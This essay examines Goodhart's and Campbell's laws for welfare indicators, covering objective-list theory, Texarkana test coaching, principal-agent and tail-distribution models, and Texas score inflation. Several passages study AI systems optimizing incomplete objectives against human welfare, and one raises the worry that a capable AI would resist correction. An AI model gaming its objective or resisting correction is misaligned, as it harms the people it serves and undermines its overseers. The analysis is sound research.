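# Goodhart failures when measures of objective welfare become targets

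## Objective goods, their measures, and the laws of Goodhart and Campbell

Schools exist largely to give people knowledge, and hospitals to give them health. Nobody can measure either good directly, so the people who run and fund these institutions watch proxies such as test scores and waiting times. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the claim that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. Applied to welfare, this means that a number that tracked some good reasonably well while people only watched it may stop tracking that good once pay, funding or punishment depends on the number. The same worry arises for AI systems, because anyone who told such a system to maximize a list of human goods would have to state the list in measurable terms.

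### What an objective list is

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, sorted accounts of a person's good into three kinds. Hedonistic theories hold that the best life for someone is the happiest one. Desire-fulfilment theories hold that it is the life that best fulfils that person's desires. Objective list theories hold that some things are good for people and others bad for them, whatever they happen to want. His examples of goods included knowledge, moral goodness, the use of reason, raising children well, developing one's talents, and awareness of true beauty. His examples of bad things included being deceived or betrayed, losing one's liberty or dignity, and enjoying cruelty.

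If welfare rests on feelings or desires, facts about a person's own mind settle what benefits that person. On an objective list theory, those facts don't settle it, because someone can want the wrong things or fail to want the right ones. Desire theorists hold that deception is bad for you because you don't want it, whereas list theorists hold that its badness for you is why you don't want it. Parfit, borrowing an example from John Rawls, describes a man who prefers counting blades of grass to doing important mathematics, though he is quite capable of the mathematics. If informed desire is all that matters, counting grass may be the better life for him, and anyone who can't accept that has a reason to consider an objective list theory.

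Objective-list theorists disagree about which goods belong on the list. Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, proposed six: achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. *The Elements of Well-Being* lists pleasure, knowledge of important matters, friendship, significant achievement and autonomy. Fletcher omits knowledge because he suspects it would be double-counted. Where knowledge seems good for someone, he suggests, the benefit may lie in the achievement of finding out what they set out to learn, or in the exercise of an intellectual virtue. Neither list includes health, but studies of hospitals can still treat a loss of health as a loss of welfare on both lists, even if health is only a means, because illness reduces achievement, friendship and pleasure.

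In this debate, "objective" refers to why something is good for a person, not to how easily an outsider can count it, and objective goods are often hard to count. Every item on Fletcher's list includes some attitude of the person whose life it is. Friendship requires affection, for example, and achievement requires an aim. A government could find out how many evenings a week its citizens spend in company and still not know whether they have friends. The theory also does not imply that anyone may force these goods on unwilling people, which Fletcher treats as a separate question.

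### From a good to a number

An indicator is a measurable quantity that stands for a good. For example, a test score is an indicator of knowledge, and waiting time in an emergency department is an indicator of prompt care and, less directly, of health. An indicator becomes a target when somebody attaches rewards, penalties or an optimization process to it.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a person's welfare were a sum of three goods, each multiplied by a weight for its importance: w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + w₃g₃, where g₁ is knowledge, g₂ is health and g₃ is friendship. No official or machine can maximize that sum directly, because nobody observes the g's. They can instead maximize something like v₁m₁ + v₂m₂, where m₁ is a test score and m₂ is a waiting time with its sign reversed. This specification can go wrong in three ways. A good may be missing, as friendship is here, so that a policy that makes people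 lose friends does not lower the total. An indicator may be poor, so that m₁ changes while g₁ does not. Or the weights may be wrong, so that maximizing the total sacrifices more health for an extra test point than anyone would accept on reflection.

Fletcher tests whether a list of goods is missing anything by imagining two people with identical bundles of goods, then giving one of them something extra. If that person now seems better off, the list was too short. He adds that these verdicts are only defeasible evidence, and they rest on intuition. He makes no claim about how to weight the goods, and he leaves open whether a good life requires some minimum of a particular good. Parfit's closing suggestion makes it even harder to add up separate goods. He thought that what is good for someone might be a composite of having things such as knowledge, mutual love and awareness of beauty, and strongly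 wanting just these things. Either half without the other might be worth little or nothing. If so, no fixed weight on knowledge could be correct, because the value of a pupil's knowledge would depend on whether the pupil cared about it.

When a school raises its test scores and its pupils know no more than before, the fault lies in how the goal was specified, not in the theory that knowledge is good for people. We need that theory, or something close to it, to see that anything went wrong. What counts against a theory of the good is a case where the very thing it equates with welfare increases, rather than just an indicator of it, and life is no better. Parfit gives such a case against the theory that welfare is the total of fulfilled desires, each counted by its strength. He imagines an injection after which you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. You have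 a lifetime's supply, and neither the drug nor the desire is pleasant or painful in itself. On this theory the injection improves your life, yet you would refuse it. An objective list theory would face the same trouble if people had everything on the list in full and still lived badly.

Hedonism and desire theories face the same problem as objective list theories. Mood surveys are an indicator of happiness and purchase records are an indicator of desire, and people can pursue either indicator at the expense of what it stands for. (Fletcher classes hedonism as an objective list with one item, since it holds that pleasure is good even for an ascetic who dreads it.) This defence of objective lists is limited, because a list might be true and still be a poor guide for institutions if every attempt to measure the goods on it failed badly.

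### Goodhart's remark

Goodhart's law began in monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks trying to control inflation began to target the quantity of money. Economists measure this quantity in several ways, for instance with or without certain bank deposits, and call each measure a monetary aggregate. As Goodhart recalled in *Goodhart's law* (2018), each country picked the aggregate whose link with national income had looked the most stable until then. By 1975 many of these links had broken down. The oil shock and the property boom and bust could explain some of this, but the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the aggregates that central banks had targeted.

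At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart observed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line" and based it on limited observation. He had in mind a new approach to monetary management that the British authorities adopted in 1971. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, Goodhart (1984) called the experience of operating it troublesome and at times unhappy.

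The joke describes a real mechanism. When the authorities change how they control people, people have a reason to change what they do, so a pattern observed under the old arrangement is no longer a safe guide. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who gave it a theoretical basis that Goodhart's remark lacked. Goodhart later extended his remark to the controllers. Officials who have announced a target want to show that they have met it, so they may not intervene when they notice the people they regulate manipulating the outcome.

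The 1975 evidence for Goodhart's law was weaker than the law's later fame suggests. If a central bank picks the monetary aggregate with the best record out of several, part of that record is luck, so the aggregate will probably do somewhat worse afterwards even if nobody responds to the target. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a 1986 paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, cites a comparison across developed economies in which the targeted aggregate in each country behaved differently from the untargeted ones. The paper takes this as a sign that people respond to targeting. That is probably part of the explanation, but luck in the original choice could also produce such a difference.

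The best-known version of Goodhart's law is later and broader than his own. Keith Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern reworded it in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a critique of the audit of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She applied it to degree classes. The more an upper-second becomes the expected result, the less it distinguishes one student from another. Her wording covers measures of anything, whereas Goodhart's concerned a relation between two economic quantities. It also drops his "tend to", so a single measure that stayed good after becoming a target would refute it. Theorists have since divided the law into several formal variants with different causes.

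### Campbell's two laws and the Texarkana contractors

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to tell whether social programmes work, came to a similar view. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, Campbell (1976) wrote: "The more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making ...". He added that the indicator will be "the more apt" to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to monitor. Campbell spoke of these as two laws, though writers usually combine them as Campbell's law. He was right to separate them, because a number can become corrupted while the work behind it carries on much as before. Goodhart's wording covers only the corruption of the number.

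Campbell's police example shows both the corruption of a statistic and the distortion of the process it measures. The clearance rate is the proportion of crimes that a police force solves. Drawing on research by Skolnick, Campbell described officers who kept the rate up by not recording complaints, or by recording them only after they had solved the case. This made the statistic unreliable. The pursuit of the rate did worse harm in plea bargaining, where it distorted the administration of justice itself. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more of the force's unsolved burglaries, and Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false.

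A target can do damage even when nobody lies. A Soviet nail factory did best by making its largest nails when planners judged output by weight, and its smallest when they judged it by the number of items. The tonnage was real, and it had been a useful summary of production before it became the official goal. It stopped being one because managers began choosing what to make in order to increase the weight. Campbell took this case from 1950s literature on Soviet industry. He took his evidence seriously but called it "predominantly anecdotal" as a whole, and he stated his laws as holding "at least for the U.S. scene".

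His clearest case comes from a school programme in Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas. Contractors used teaching machines and individual instruction to teach children who had fallen behind. Under a "performance contract", their pay depended on how much each pupil's score on an achievement test rose. An outside evaluator discovered that the contractors were teaching the children the answers to specific items on the final test.

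The contractors argued in their defence that the agreed goal was, by definition, an improvement in scores on that one test. Campbell recognized the doctrine behind this argument, that a concept means no more than the procedure for measuring it, and reported that people generally thought the affair scandalous. The defence is hard to fault as a reading of the contract. It fails only if the goal was always knowledge and the score merely stood in for it. The schools surely wanted knowledge, but on the contractors' reading nothing in the agreement distinguished that goal from higher scores.

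Coaching on similar items from other tests was a harder case, and Campbell reported that people were still arguing about it. A child who practises fractions on another test's questions may well learn fractions. Campbell held that achievement tests can be valuable indicators under normal teaching aimed at general competence, but lose this value when the scores become the goal. The same test can therefore be a good measure in one school and a bad one in another, depending on the consequences attached to its scores.

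Campbell gives no scores for the Texarkana children, and his account does not establish whether they learned less than they would have without the contractors. They were getting supplementary lessons, some of which may have worked. The case is good evidence that a reward spoiled a measure, but weak evidence that the children ended up knowing less as a result.

### Measure inflation and harm to the good

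A Goodhart failure occurs when optimizing an indicator causes measure inflation, harm to the good, or both. Measure inflation means that the indicator rises more than the good it stands for. Harm to the good means that pursuing the indicator reduces the good.

Suppose a district starts paying schools for test scores and the average rises by ten points, but the pupils' gain in knowledge accounts for only four. The other six points are inflation, though the pupils still know more than they did. If they had learned nothing, all ten points would be inflation, but they would have lost no knowledge. If drilling the answers had crowded out lessons and left them knowing less, they would also have been harmed. Harm can also occur without inflation. For example, hospital managers might move nurses off the wards to shorten a queue. The queue might get no shorter, while the patients on the wards end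 up worse off.

Many inaccurate measurements are not Goodhart failures. A pupil may score differently on Monday and Thursday because of sleep and luck. Campbell noted that psychologists distinguish such variable error from constant error, or bias, which shifts measurements in one direction. Variable error largely cancels out across many pupils, and attaching a bonus to the result does not increase it.

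A measure can be biased before anyone pursues it as a target. The American census undercounted young Black men during a period when, according to Campbell, its figures played almost no part in political decisions. The undercount was serious, but no target had caused it. Campbell still trusted the census more than the vote counts in Chicago, because votes had long decided jobs, money and power. A bias is an example of Goodhart's law only if it appears or widens because people are pursuing the measure.

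People can still exploit random error to game an indicator, which means raising it by methods they know don't serve the good. Campbell reported rumours that some remedial programmes took only the pupils with the lowest scores on a first test. Some of those pupils had just had a bad day and would do better the second time without any teaching. He also reported rumours that other programmes gave the first test in a way that kept scores down.

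A rising score alone is therefore weak evidence that the good has improved. Detecting inflation requires an audit measure, meaning a second indicator of the same good that carries no reward, and a way to tell whether the target caused the gap between the two measures. Harm is usually much harder to detect, because that requires an estimate of what would have happened to the good without the target. A district that finds that six points of its ten-point gain are inflation still does not know whether its pupils would have been better off without the bonus.

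## Formal models of why an optimized measure departs from the good

In a formal model, unlike in a real school district, the good is a known quantity, so modellers can work out what happens to it as the measure rises. Their results depend on what they assume about the agent, the goods and the errors in the measure, and these assumptions vary considerably.

### Paying for one task out of two

In economics, a principal is someone who delegates work to an agent. In the standard theory, the principal cannot see how hard the agent works, so she pays by results. She limits how much of the pay depends on results only because results depend partly on luck, and most agents dislike that risk. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) wanted to explain why employers so often pay fixed wages even when they have good, objective measures of output. Their explanation is that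 most jobs contain several tasks, some of which employers can measure much better than others.

An employer hires an agent to put effort t₁ into a task she can measure and t₂ into one she cannot. His effort is worth B(t₁, t₂) to her and imposes a burden of C(t₁, t₂) on him in time and trouble. She observes t₁ through a noisy figure with variance σ², and pays him a fixed sum plus α for each unit of that figure. He works on the measured task until the added burden per unit of effort equals α. He works on the unmeasured task until more effort would become a burden. That level of effort may be well above zero, since many people like doing part of their job properly. If the tasks compete for his time, a higher α leads him to do more of the measured task and less of the other.

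The employer's best rate of reward is then

α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on each task, and r is the agent's risk aversion. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how steeply the burden of each task grows, and C₁₂ is how much effort on one task adds to the burden of the other. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured effort the employer loses for each unit of measured effort she gains. If the ratio is one half and unmeasured effort is worth twice as much to her as measured effort, the loss cancels the gain and the best reward is zero.

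Weak rewards are therefore best when the tasks compete strongly and the unmeasured one matters a lot. Noise in the measure also favours weak rewards if the agent dislikes risk. In one case the best reward is zero, even with a perfect measure and an agent who doesn't mind risk. This happens when the agent finds the two kinds of effort interchangeable, will do a fair amount of work for a flat wage, and produces nothing of value if he neglects the unmeasured task altogether. Any reward for the measured task would then pull him away from the unmeasured one, which the employer cannot do without.

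Rewards can still be useful in this model. If effort on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative, and a reward for the measured task improves both. For example, a teacher who marks more spelling tests may learn which pupils cannot read. An employer also has good reason to offer a bonus if the agent would do nothing without one.

### Ten hours in a hospital

Suppose a hospital divides 10 hours of staff time between prompt treatment (w hours) and thorough care (c hours). Officials can measure w but not c. Patients' welfare is √w + √c, so each extra hour spent on either one helps less than the one before.

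| Hours of prompt treatment (w) | Hours of thorough care (c) | Welfare (√w + √c) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

If the hospital starts at w = 2 and officials reward prompt treatment, the indicator rises to 10. Welfare rises until w = 5 and then falls. The reported figure for w is accurate throughout, and nobody cheats. Welfare falls because staff spend fewer hours on thorough care.

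Whether the target has harmed patients depends on the comparison. At w = 7 they are worse off than they would be at w = 5, but still better off than before the target. At w = 8 their welfare is the same as before the target, so an evaluator who compared welfare before and after would find no effect, even though the target had first raised welfare and then lowered it again. Patients are worse off than they would be with no target only when w exceeds 8.

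The example also explains why the same reward can help in one hospital and hurt in another. A modest reward for prompt treatment moves staff who have neglected the queue towards the best division of their time, but any reward for w makes things worse where staff already divide their time well.

### Four kinds of failure

Competition between tasks is one of several ways a Goodhart failure can arise. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four by what breaks the link between the measure and the goal.

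Regressional failure comes from noise. The options with the highest measured values tend to be ones whose values were overestimated, so they will usually turn out worse than they looked. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives figures that can be applied to a health ministry choosing among ten programmes. Five have a true value of 10, and the ministry's estimates of them have a standard deviation of 2. The other five are harmful, with a true value of −20, and the ministry knows so little about them that its estimates have a standard deviation of 100. Every estimate is right on average, but if the ministry funds the programme with the highest estimate, it will pick a harmful one about nine times in ten.

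In extremal failure, a relationship that held in the ordinary range no longer holds at the extremes. During a famine, heavier children are generally healthier, so a relief agency can reasonably use weight as an indicator of health. If it kept maximizing weight after the famine ended, it would make children obese. The hospital's target also fails in this way, because prompt treatment and welfare rise together only up to w = 5.

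Causal failure occurs when someone tries to improve the good by changing a measure that was only a sign of it. Children in homes full of books tend to read well, partly because parents who love reading both buy books and read aloud. A ministry that delivered a hundred books to every home would raise the number of books without changing the parents. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills. Scores on two tests may have been correlated partly because some pupils had those skills and others did not. Once everyone has them, a pupil's score on one test probably predicts their score on the other less well.

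Adversarial failure requires a second party with aims of its own. In a story that Manheim and Garrabrant call "supposed", British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras. People bred cobras to collect the reward, and the country ended up with more snakes than before. Manheim and Garrabrant classify Campbell's law as adversarial failure because the people an indicator affects set out to corrupt it.

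Pure noise inflates the measure but need not harm the good. If the ministry had been equally uncertain about all ten programmes, its favourite would probably have fallen short of expectations but still been a sensible choice. The choice in the example is harmful because the worst programmes also have the largest errors. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that nobody can entirely avoid regressional failure, because every inexact measure contains some error. The other kinds depend on circumstances, and only the adversarial kind requires someone whose goals differ from those of the person setting the target. An AI system that pursued its objective without trying to deceive anyone could still produce the three non-adversarial kinds.

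### Objectives that omit something people value

Holmstrom and Milgrom's agent has interests of his own, such as leisure and a steady income, but an AI system may have none apart from its objective. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) attributes the conflict between people and such a system to the impossibility of specifying an objective completely and correctly. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares this to the difficulty of writing contracts, because AI designers and contract drafters both have to turn their intentions into terms they can implement.

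*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens when an objective omits some of what people value. In the model, people care about L attributes of the world, and more of each is always better. Resources are limited, so past some point nobody can increase one attribute without reducing another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. A designer gives a machine an objective that includes only J of the attributes, where J < L, and the machine maximizes that objective.

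Their first theorem states that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective will be at its floor, which in the hospital example means c = 0. If a missing attribute were above its floor, the machine could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the objective. That would raise the objective, so the state would not be final.

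An attribute at its floor is not necessarily a disaster, but the second theorem gives the condition under which people are sure to lose. Roughly, for any level of welfare, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either physically impossible or below that level. Diminishing returns are the natural way to meet this condition. If it holds and the floor of a missing attribute is low enough, optimizing the incomplete objective will eventually drive welfare below any chosen level, whichever attributes the designer included and however the machine optimizes.

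The loss in the hospital example depends heavily on these assumptions. With welfare at √w + √c, the loss is limited because hours of care cannot fall below zero, so welfare cannot fall below 3.16. If welfare were log w + log c, it would fall without limit as hours of thorough care approached zero. If welfare were w + c, an hour would add the same welfare wherever staff spent it, so the one-sided target would not harm patients.

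In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one reviewer wrote that the assumptions about strictly increasing functions were "doing a lot of work" and paraphrased the second theorem as a near-tautology. Another doubted that a fixed list of numbers, combined into a single value, could represent human preferences at all. Parfit's suggestion that the good is a composite raises the same doubt. The reviewers found no errors in the proofs. The theorem is mainly useful for listing what must be true for an omission to be ruinous.

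Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also considered remedies. The simplest is to forbid the machine to change any attribute that its objective omits. This prevents the loss, but it can also prevent improvements. For example, a hospital that starts with 8 hours of thorough care and may not reduce them can never reach the better division at w = 5. One of the reviewers also objected that if a tree is growing and its height is not in the objective, a machine told to keep everything else constant would have to keep cutting the tree back.

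Another remedy is to revise the objective as conditions change. At each stage the designer includes the attributes that would add most to welfare for a given use of resources. If the machine wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for people to respond, every stage brings an improvement. At w = 2 an extra hour of prompt treatment adds about twice as much welfare as an hour of thorough care, so a waiting-time target is the right one. At w = 5 the two add the same amount, and officials should drop the target. However, officials must know how much thorough care is worth to tell when they have reached that point. The reviewer who raised the tree example objected that a designer who knew this could have written the full objective from the start.

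### How large the errors can get

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's machine measures its chosen attributes perfectly. Other theorists have studied a measure that covers the whole good but with some error, M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the good and ξ is the error. They model optimization pressure by keeping only the options whose M exceeds a threshold, then calculating how the average G of those options changes as the threshold rises.

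How far an optimized measure departs from the good depends largely on the tails of two distributions, that of the good and that of the measure's errors. A distribution's tail describes how quickly very large values become rare. Adult height has a light tail, so nobody is twice the average height. Wealth has a heavy tail, and a few people have many thousands of times the average. If the errors have a heavy tail and the good does not, an option with an extremely high score almost certainly has it because of a very large error.

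*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure further becomes useless and strong when it becomes harmful. It works out several cases, mostly assuming that the measure's errors are independent of the good. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves related results for wider families of distributions. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption.

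| The good | The error | Are they linked? | What happens to the good as pressure grows | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | No | Keeps rising | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| No upper limit | Tail lighter than any exponential | No | Rises without limit | Kwa and colleagues |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | No | Keeps rising, and the measure stays excellent | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
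| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Exponential | No | Rises, then levels off | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Power law | No | Rises, then falls back to the average | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Exponential | Power law | Yes: large errors go with little of the good | Falls to its minimum | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
| No lower limit | Power law | Yes: the tail is thickest where the good is lowest | Falls without limit | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |

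When a measure's errors have heavy tails, only mild selection on it is safe, even if it tracks the good closely. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule, if the measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the good, choosing more strictly than the top 49 per cent of options can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about the top 14 per cent, and choosing the top 1 per cent safely would require 0.99995. Few if any tests of knowledge or health come near that, so if errors in welfare measures do have heavy tails, institutions should select on them only gently.

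Independence also limits the damage, because an option with more of the good needs less luck to clear any given threshold. The options that clear it are therefore, on average, at least as good as a random choice. The worst possible outcome is what Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart, in which the measure climbs without limit while the good ends up no higher than if nobody had optimized. An institution would then have wasted its effort and lost any early gains, but it would not have pushed the good below its starting point.

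To push the good below that point, the errors have to be linked to the good. A link alone isn't enough, however. Majka and El-Mhamdi studied a good and an error that are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. For a high threshold m, the average good among the survivors is approximately

m·(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

The numerator, a + c, is the covariance between the measure and the good. So in this setting, if the measure is positively correlated with the good before selection, selecting harder on it always brings more of the good. Among the top options the correlation fades to zero, and someone looking only at those options might conclude that the measure had become worthless. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign.

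In their harmful example, the error has a heavy tail and depends on the good. The largest errors tend to occur where there is least of the good, so selecting for high scores selects bad options. With one choice of the tail's shape, doubling the threshold cuts the average good to a quarter. The good falls faster when the error's tail is thinner, so the usual summary, that thick tails in the error make optimization dangerous, is reliable only when the errors are independent of the good.

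Optimizing a measure can also fail when its errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues describe a measure that is right on average at every level of the good, with errors that are normally distributed for mediocre options and zero for all others. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from mediocre options with large positive errors, so the good stays within the mediocre range however hard one selects. A measure of school quality would have this defect if it were exact for excellent and terrible schools but erratic for ordinary ones.

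In the hospital, error and good are linked because staff raise the measure by taking hours away from the part of the good that officials do not measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated another such link, in a system that recommends content to someone whose tastes shift towards whatever they have already seen. The designers' measure underestimated this effect. Across 100,000 candidate systems, the measure and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the system that did best on the measure scored 61,099 on it and only 986 on the true goal. The best available system would have scored 56,539 on the true goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard so simple an example as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that a measure can correlate well with the true goal overall and still favour an option that does badly on that goal.

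Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can write down the true goal of a general-purpose AI system, so nobody can know how the discrepancy between the measure and that goal is distributed or find in advance the point where optimization becomes harmful. They consider the strong form of Goodhart's law a plausible default for such systems and call for a limit on how far developers optimize them.

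The first part of this argument is persuasive, but the default is harder to establish. Ignorance of the distribution does not by itself make the worst distribution likely. Maier and colleagues reply that an objective leaves many features of the world unconstrained, and the discrepancy can grow along any of them. This is a reasonable worry, but none of the theorems implies it. People who cannot locate the turning point in advance may also still notice when they reach it. For example, a hospital that audits how thorough its care is could relax its target when that measure falls. Maier and colleagues fear that a capable AI system would resist correction by then, but this is a claim about AI systems and does not follow from Goodhart's law.

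### Why not add the missing variables?

An obvious response is that the designer should have written a better objective. If officials want thorough care, they should measure and reward it. A salesperson who gets a bonus for each car sold may sell at a loss, and the employer can prevent that by basing the bonus partly on profit. On this view, Goodhart failures result from careless specification, and more thought would prevent them.

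Much of this is true. If the hospital's target were √w + √c, staff would choose w = 5 and patients would do as well as possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example also supports the objection. They describe a website whose value is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The site's total value rises with each attribute included in the objective, from 10 with one to 14.1 with two, 17.3 with three and 20 with all four.

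The second theorem, however, applies to any J smaller than L. Where a missing attribute can fall far enough, an objective that covers 99 of 100 attributes still leads to an arbitrarily large loss. Adding variables therefore escapes the theorem only if the objective ends up including everything people value. Even a philosopher's list as short as Fletcher's, which has six items, would have to grow, because an optimizer needs quantities that it can compute, and friendship or achievement would have to become many such quantities before a machine could pursue it. The designer would also need to know when the list was complete, which is difficult because people often discover that they valued something only after they have lost it.

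A specification can fail because it omits something that matters, but also because it uses poor indicators or wrong weights. Suppose the officials measure both kinds of care and set the target at 2w + c. Staff maximize this target by spending all ten hours on prompt treatment, and welfare drops to 3.16, as it did when the target ignored thorough care. If officials instead measure thorough care by counting entries in patients' charts, staff have a reason to write more entries. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula also gives a reason to be cautious about adding noisy measures, because an agent who dislikes risk has to be paid more when his income depends more on luck.

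In a more ambitious version of the proposal, the machine would treat its objective as an uncertain estimate of what people value and improve the estimate as it learns. Arbital's entry argues that the designer must still define what the machine is estimating. No amount of learning will correct an error in that definition, and a powerful search may find it. Suppose the designer defines human values as whatever human brains most want. A machine that understood brains perfectly might conclude that it should give everyone heroin, and it would no longer treat their protests as evidence of a mistake.

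A designer might find the theorem's other assumptions easier to defeat than the one about completeness. Laws and professional duties can raise the floors, keeping thorough care above a safe minimum even if the target omits it. The goods need not compete, since an institution with slack can often improve one without reducing another. Nor does anyone have to push the objective as high as it will go. Adding variables works best alongside these protections, which limit the damage from whatever the designer has forgotten. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest that combining several measures of the same good may also average out some of the error.

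### From possible failures to actual ones

Mathematical models can show that an honest, accurate measure may rise while the good falls, and under what conditions this happens. The jointly normal case is a counterexample to Strathern's exceptionless version of the law, at least if a good measure is one whose pursuit brings more of the good.

None of these theorems gives the proportion of schools, hospitals or AI systems that meet its conditions. To estimate it, researchers would have to measure how strongly tasks compete for staff time, how far neglected goods can fall, and how errors behave among the highest scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of tails in real applications. Kwa and colleagues sampled the scores that a few openly available AI models give to text and found results mostly consistent with light tails. They warn that the errors in such scores are probably not independent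 of the good, in which case light tails offer less protection. For schools and hospitals, the most direct evidence comes from comparing the rewarded figures with other records of the same good.

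## School test scores checked against other tests and answer sheets

Pupils who have learned more about fractions should do better on any fair test of fractions, so an audit measure, such as an unrewarded test of the same subject, can expose inflated scores. If scores rise steeply on the rewarded test but barely move on the unrewarded one, either the pupils have learned something narrower than the subject or some of the scores are false.

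American researchers usually check state tests against the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal programme that tests samples of pupils. Teachers have little reason to coach for it, because no school receives its own score. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, trained administrators run the sessions instead of class teachers, and a national panel decides what pupils should know.

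NAEP is still an imperfect audit. Pupils may not try hard on a test that doesn't count, although this would distort a gain only if their effort changed over time. NAEP also covers few subjects and grades, at intervals of several years. Researchers can use it to check a state's gains but not a particular school's.

### Texas on two tests

Texas fully introduced its own test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS), in 1994. Pupils had to pass it to graduate from high school, and officials used its results in evaluating teachers and principals and, in some cases, in setting their pay. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared these gains with the state's gains on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP).

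They expressed each gain as an effect size, which is the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation of scores. For scale, third-graders in small classes in Tennessee outscored those in large classes by about 0.25 standard deviations in reading.

| Subject and grade | Texas gain on NAEP | Texas gain on TAAS | Texas and the nation on NAEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, grade 4 | 0.13 for white pupils, 0.15 for pupils of colour | 0.31 to 0.49, depending on the group | Similar gains |
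| Mathematics, grade 4 | 0.25 to 0.43 | Much larger than on NAEP | Texas gained substantially more |
| Mathematics, grade 8 | Small | Much larger than on NAEP | Texas gained slightly more |
| Reading, grade 8 | No comparable data | 0.28 for white, 0.45 for Black and 0.37 for Hispanic pupils | No comparable data |

The fourth-grade reading figures cover 1994 to 1998 on both tests. White pupils gained 0.31 on TAAS and 0.13 on NAEP, so their gain on NAEP, the unrewarded test, was about two-fifths of their gain on TAAS. The mathematics comparison is less exact because the NAEP gains run from 1992 to 1996 and the TAAS gains from 1994 to 1998.

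Klein and colleagues also compared fourth-graders in one year with eighth-graders four years later, which roughly follows the same generation of pupils. By this measure, pupils in Texas learned at about the same rate as pupils nationally. Between 1992 and 1996, white pupils in Texas gained 56 points in mathematics on NAEP's scale, compared with 54 nationally. Hispanic pupils gained 47 points in Texas and 49 nationally, and Black pupils gained 50 in both. In reading, each group in Texas gained one point less than the same group nationally.

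The choice of test mattered even more for measuring racial inequality. On NAEP, the reading gap between white and Black fourth-graders widened slightly between 1994 and 1998, to one standard deviation. On TAAS, the gap between white and Black pupils shrank to about half its size on NAEP. A ceiling effect may explain part of the narrowing, since some strong pupils answered nearly every TAAS question correctly and had little room to improve. But a ceiling would also hold down the average gain on TAAS, so it cannot explain why that gain was so large.

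Klein and colleagues did not know what caused the discrepancy. They thought coaching was a plausible explanation, because Texas released the questions after each test and the next year's version looked much the same. Teachers also reported spending much of their class time on preparation.

NAEP scores can be misleading too. Klein and colleagues cite evidence from Haney that Texas was excluding more pupils with disabilities from testing, and that more pupils were dropping out or repeating a grade. Each of these changes can raise a grade's average score without anyone learning more. Checking scores against a second test can expose coaching for the first, but it does not protect against selection if the same pupils are missing from both.

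Klein and colleagues gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the pupils had taken TAAS. Individual pupils' scores on TAAS mathematics and the other mathematics test had a correlation of 0.46, but school averages on the same two tests had a correlation of only 0.02. A school's average TAAS mathematics score could therefore predict almost nothing about its average on the other test. Averages usually correlate more strongly than individual scores because individual luck cancels out, and these schools' averages on the other mathematics test and a science test had a correlation of 0.78.

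Klein and colleagues were rightly reluctant to generalize from the 20 schools, which came from one part of Texas and did not represent even that part. Poorer schools in the sample did no worse on TAAS than richer ones, which is very unusual. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* reports that the usual link between poverty and low scores appears in data for all Texas schools. The statewide comparison with NAEP is much better evidence.

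### The rival study and the question of content

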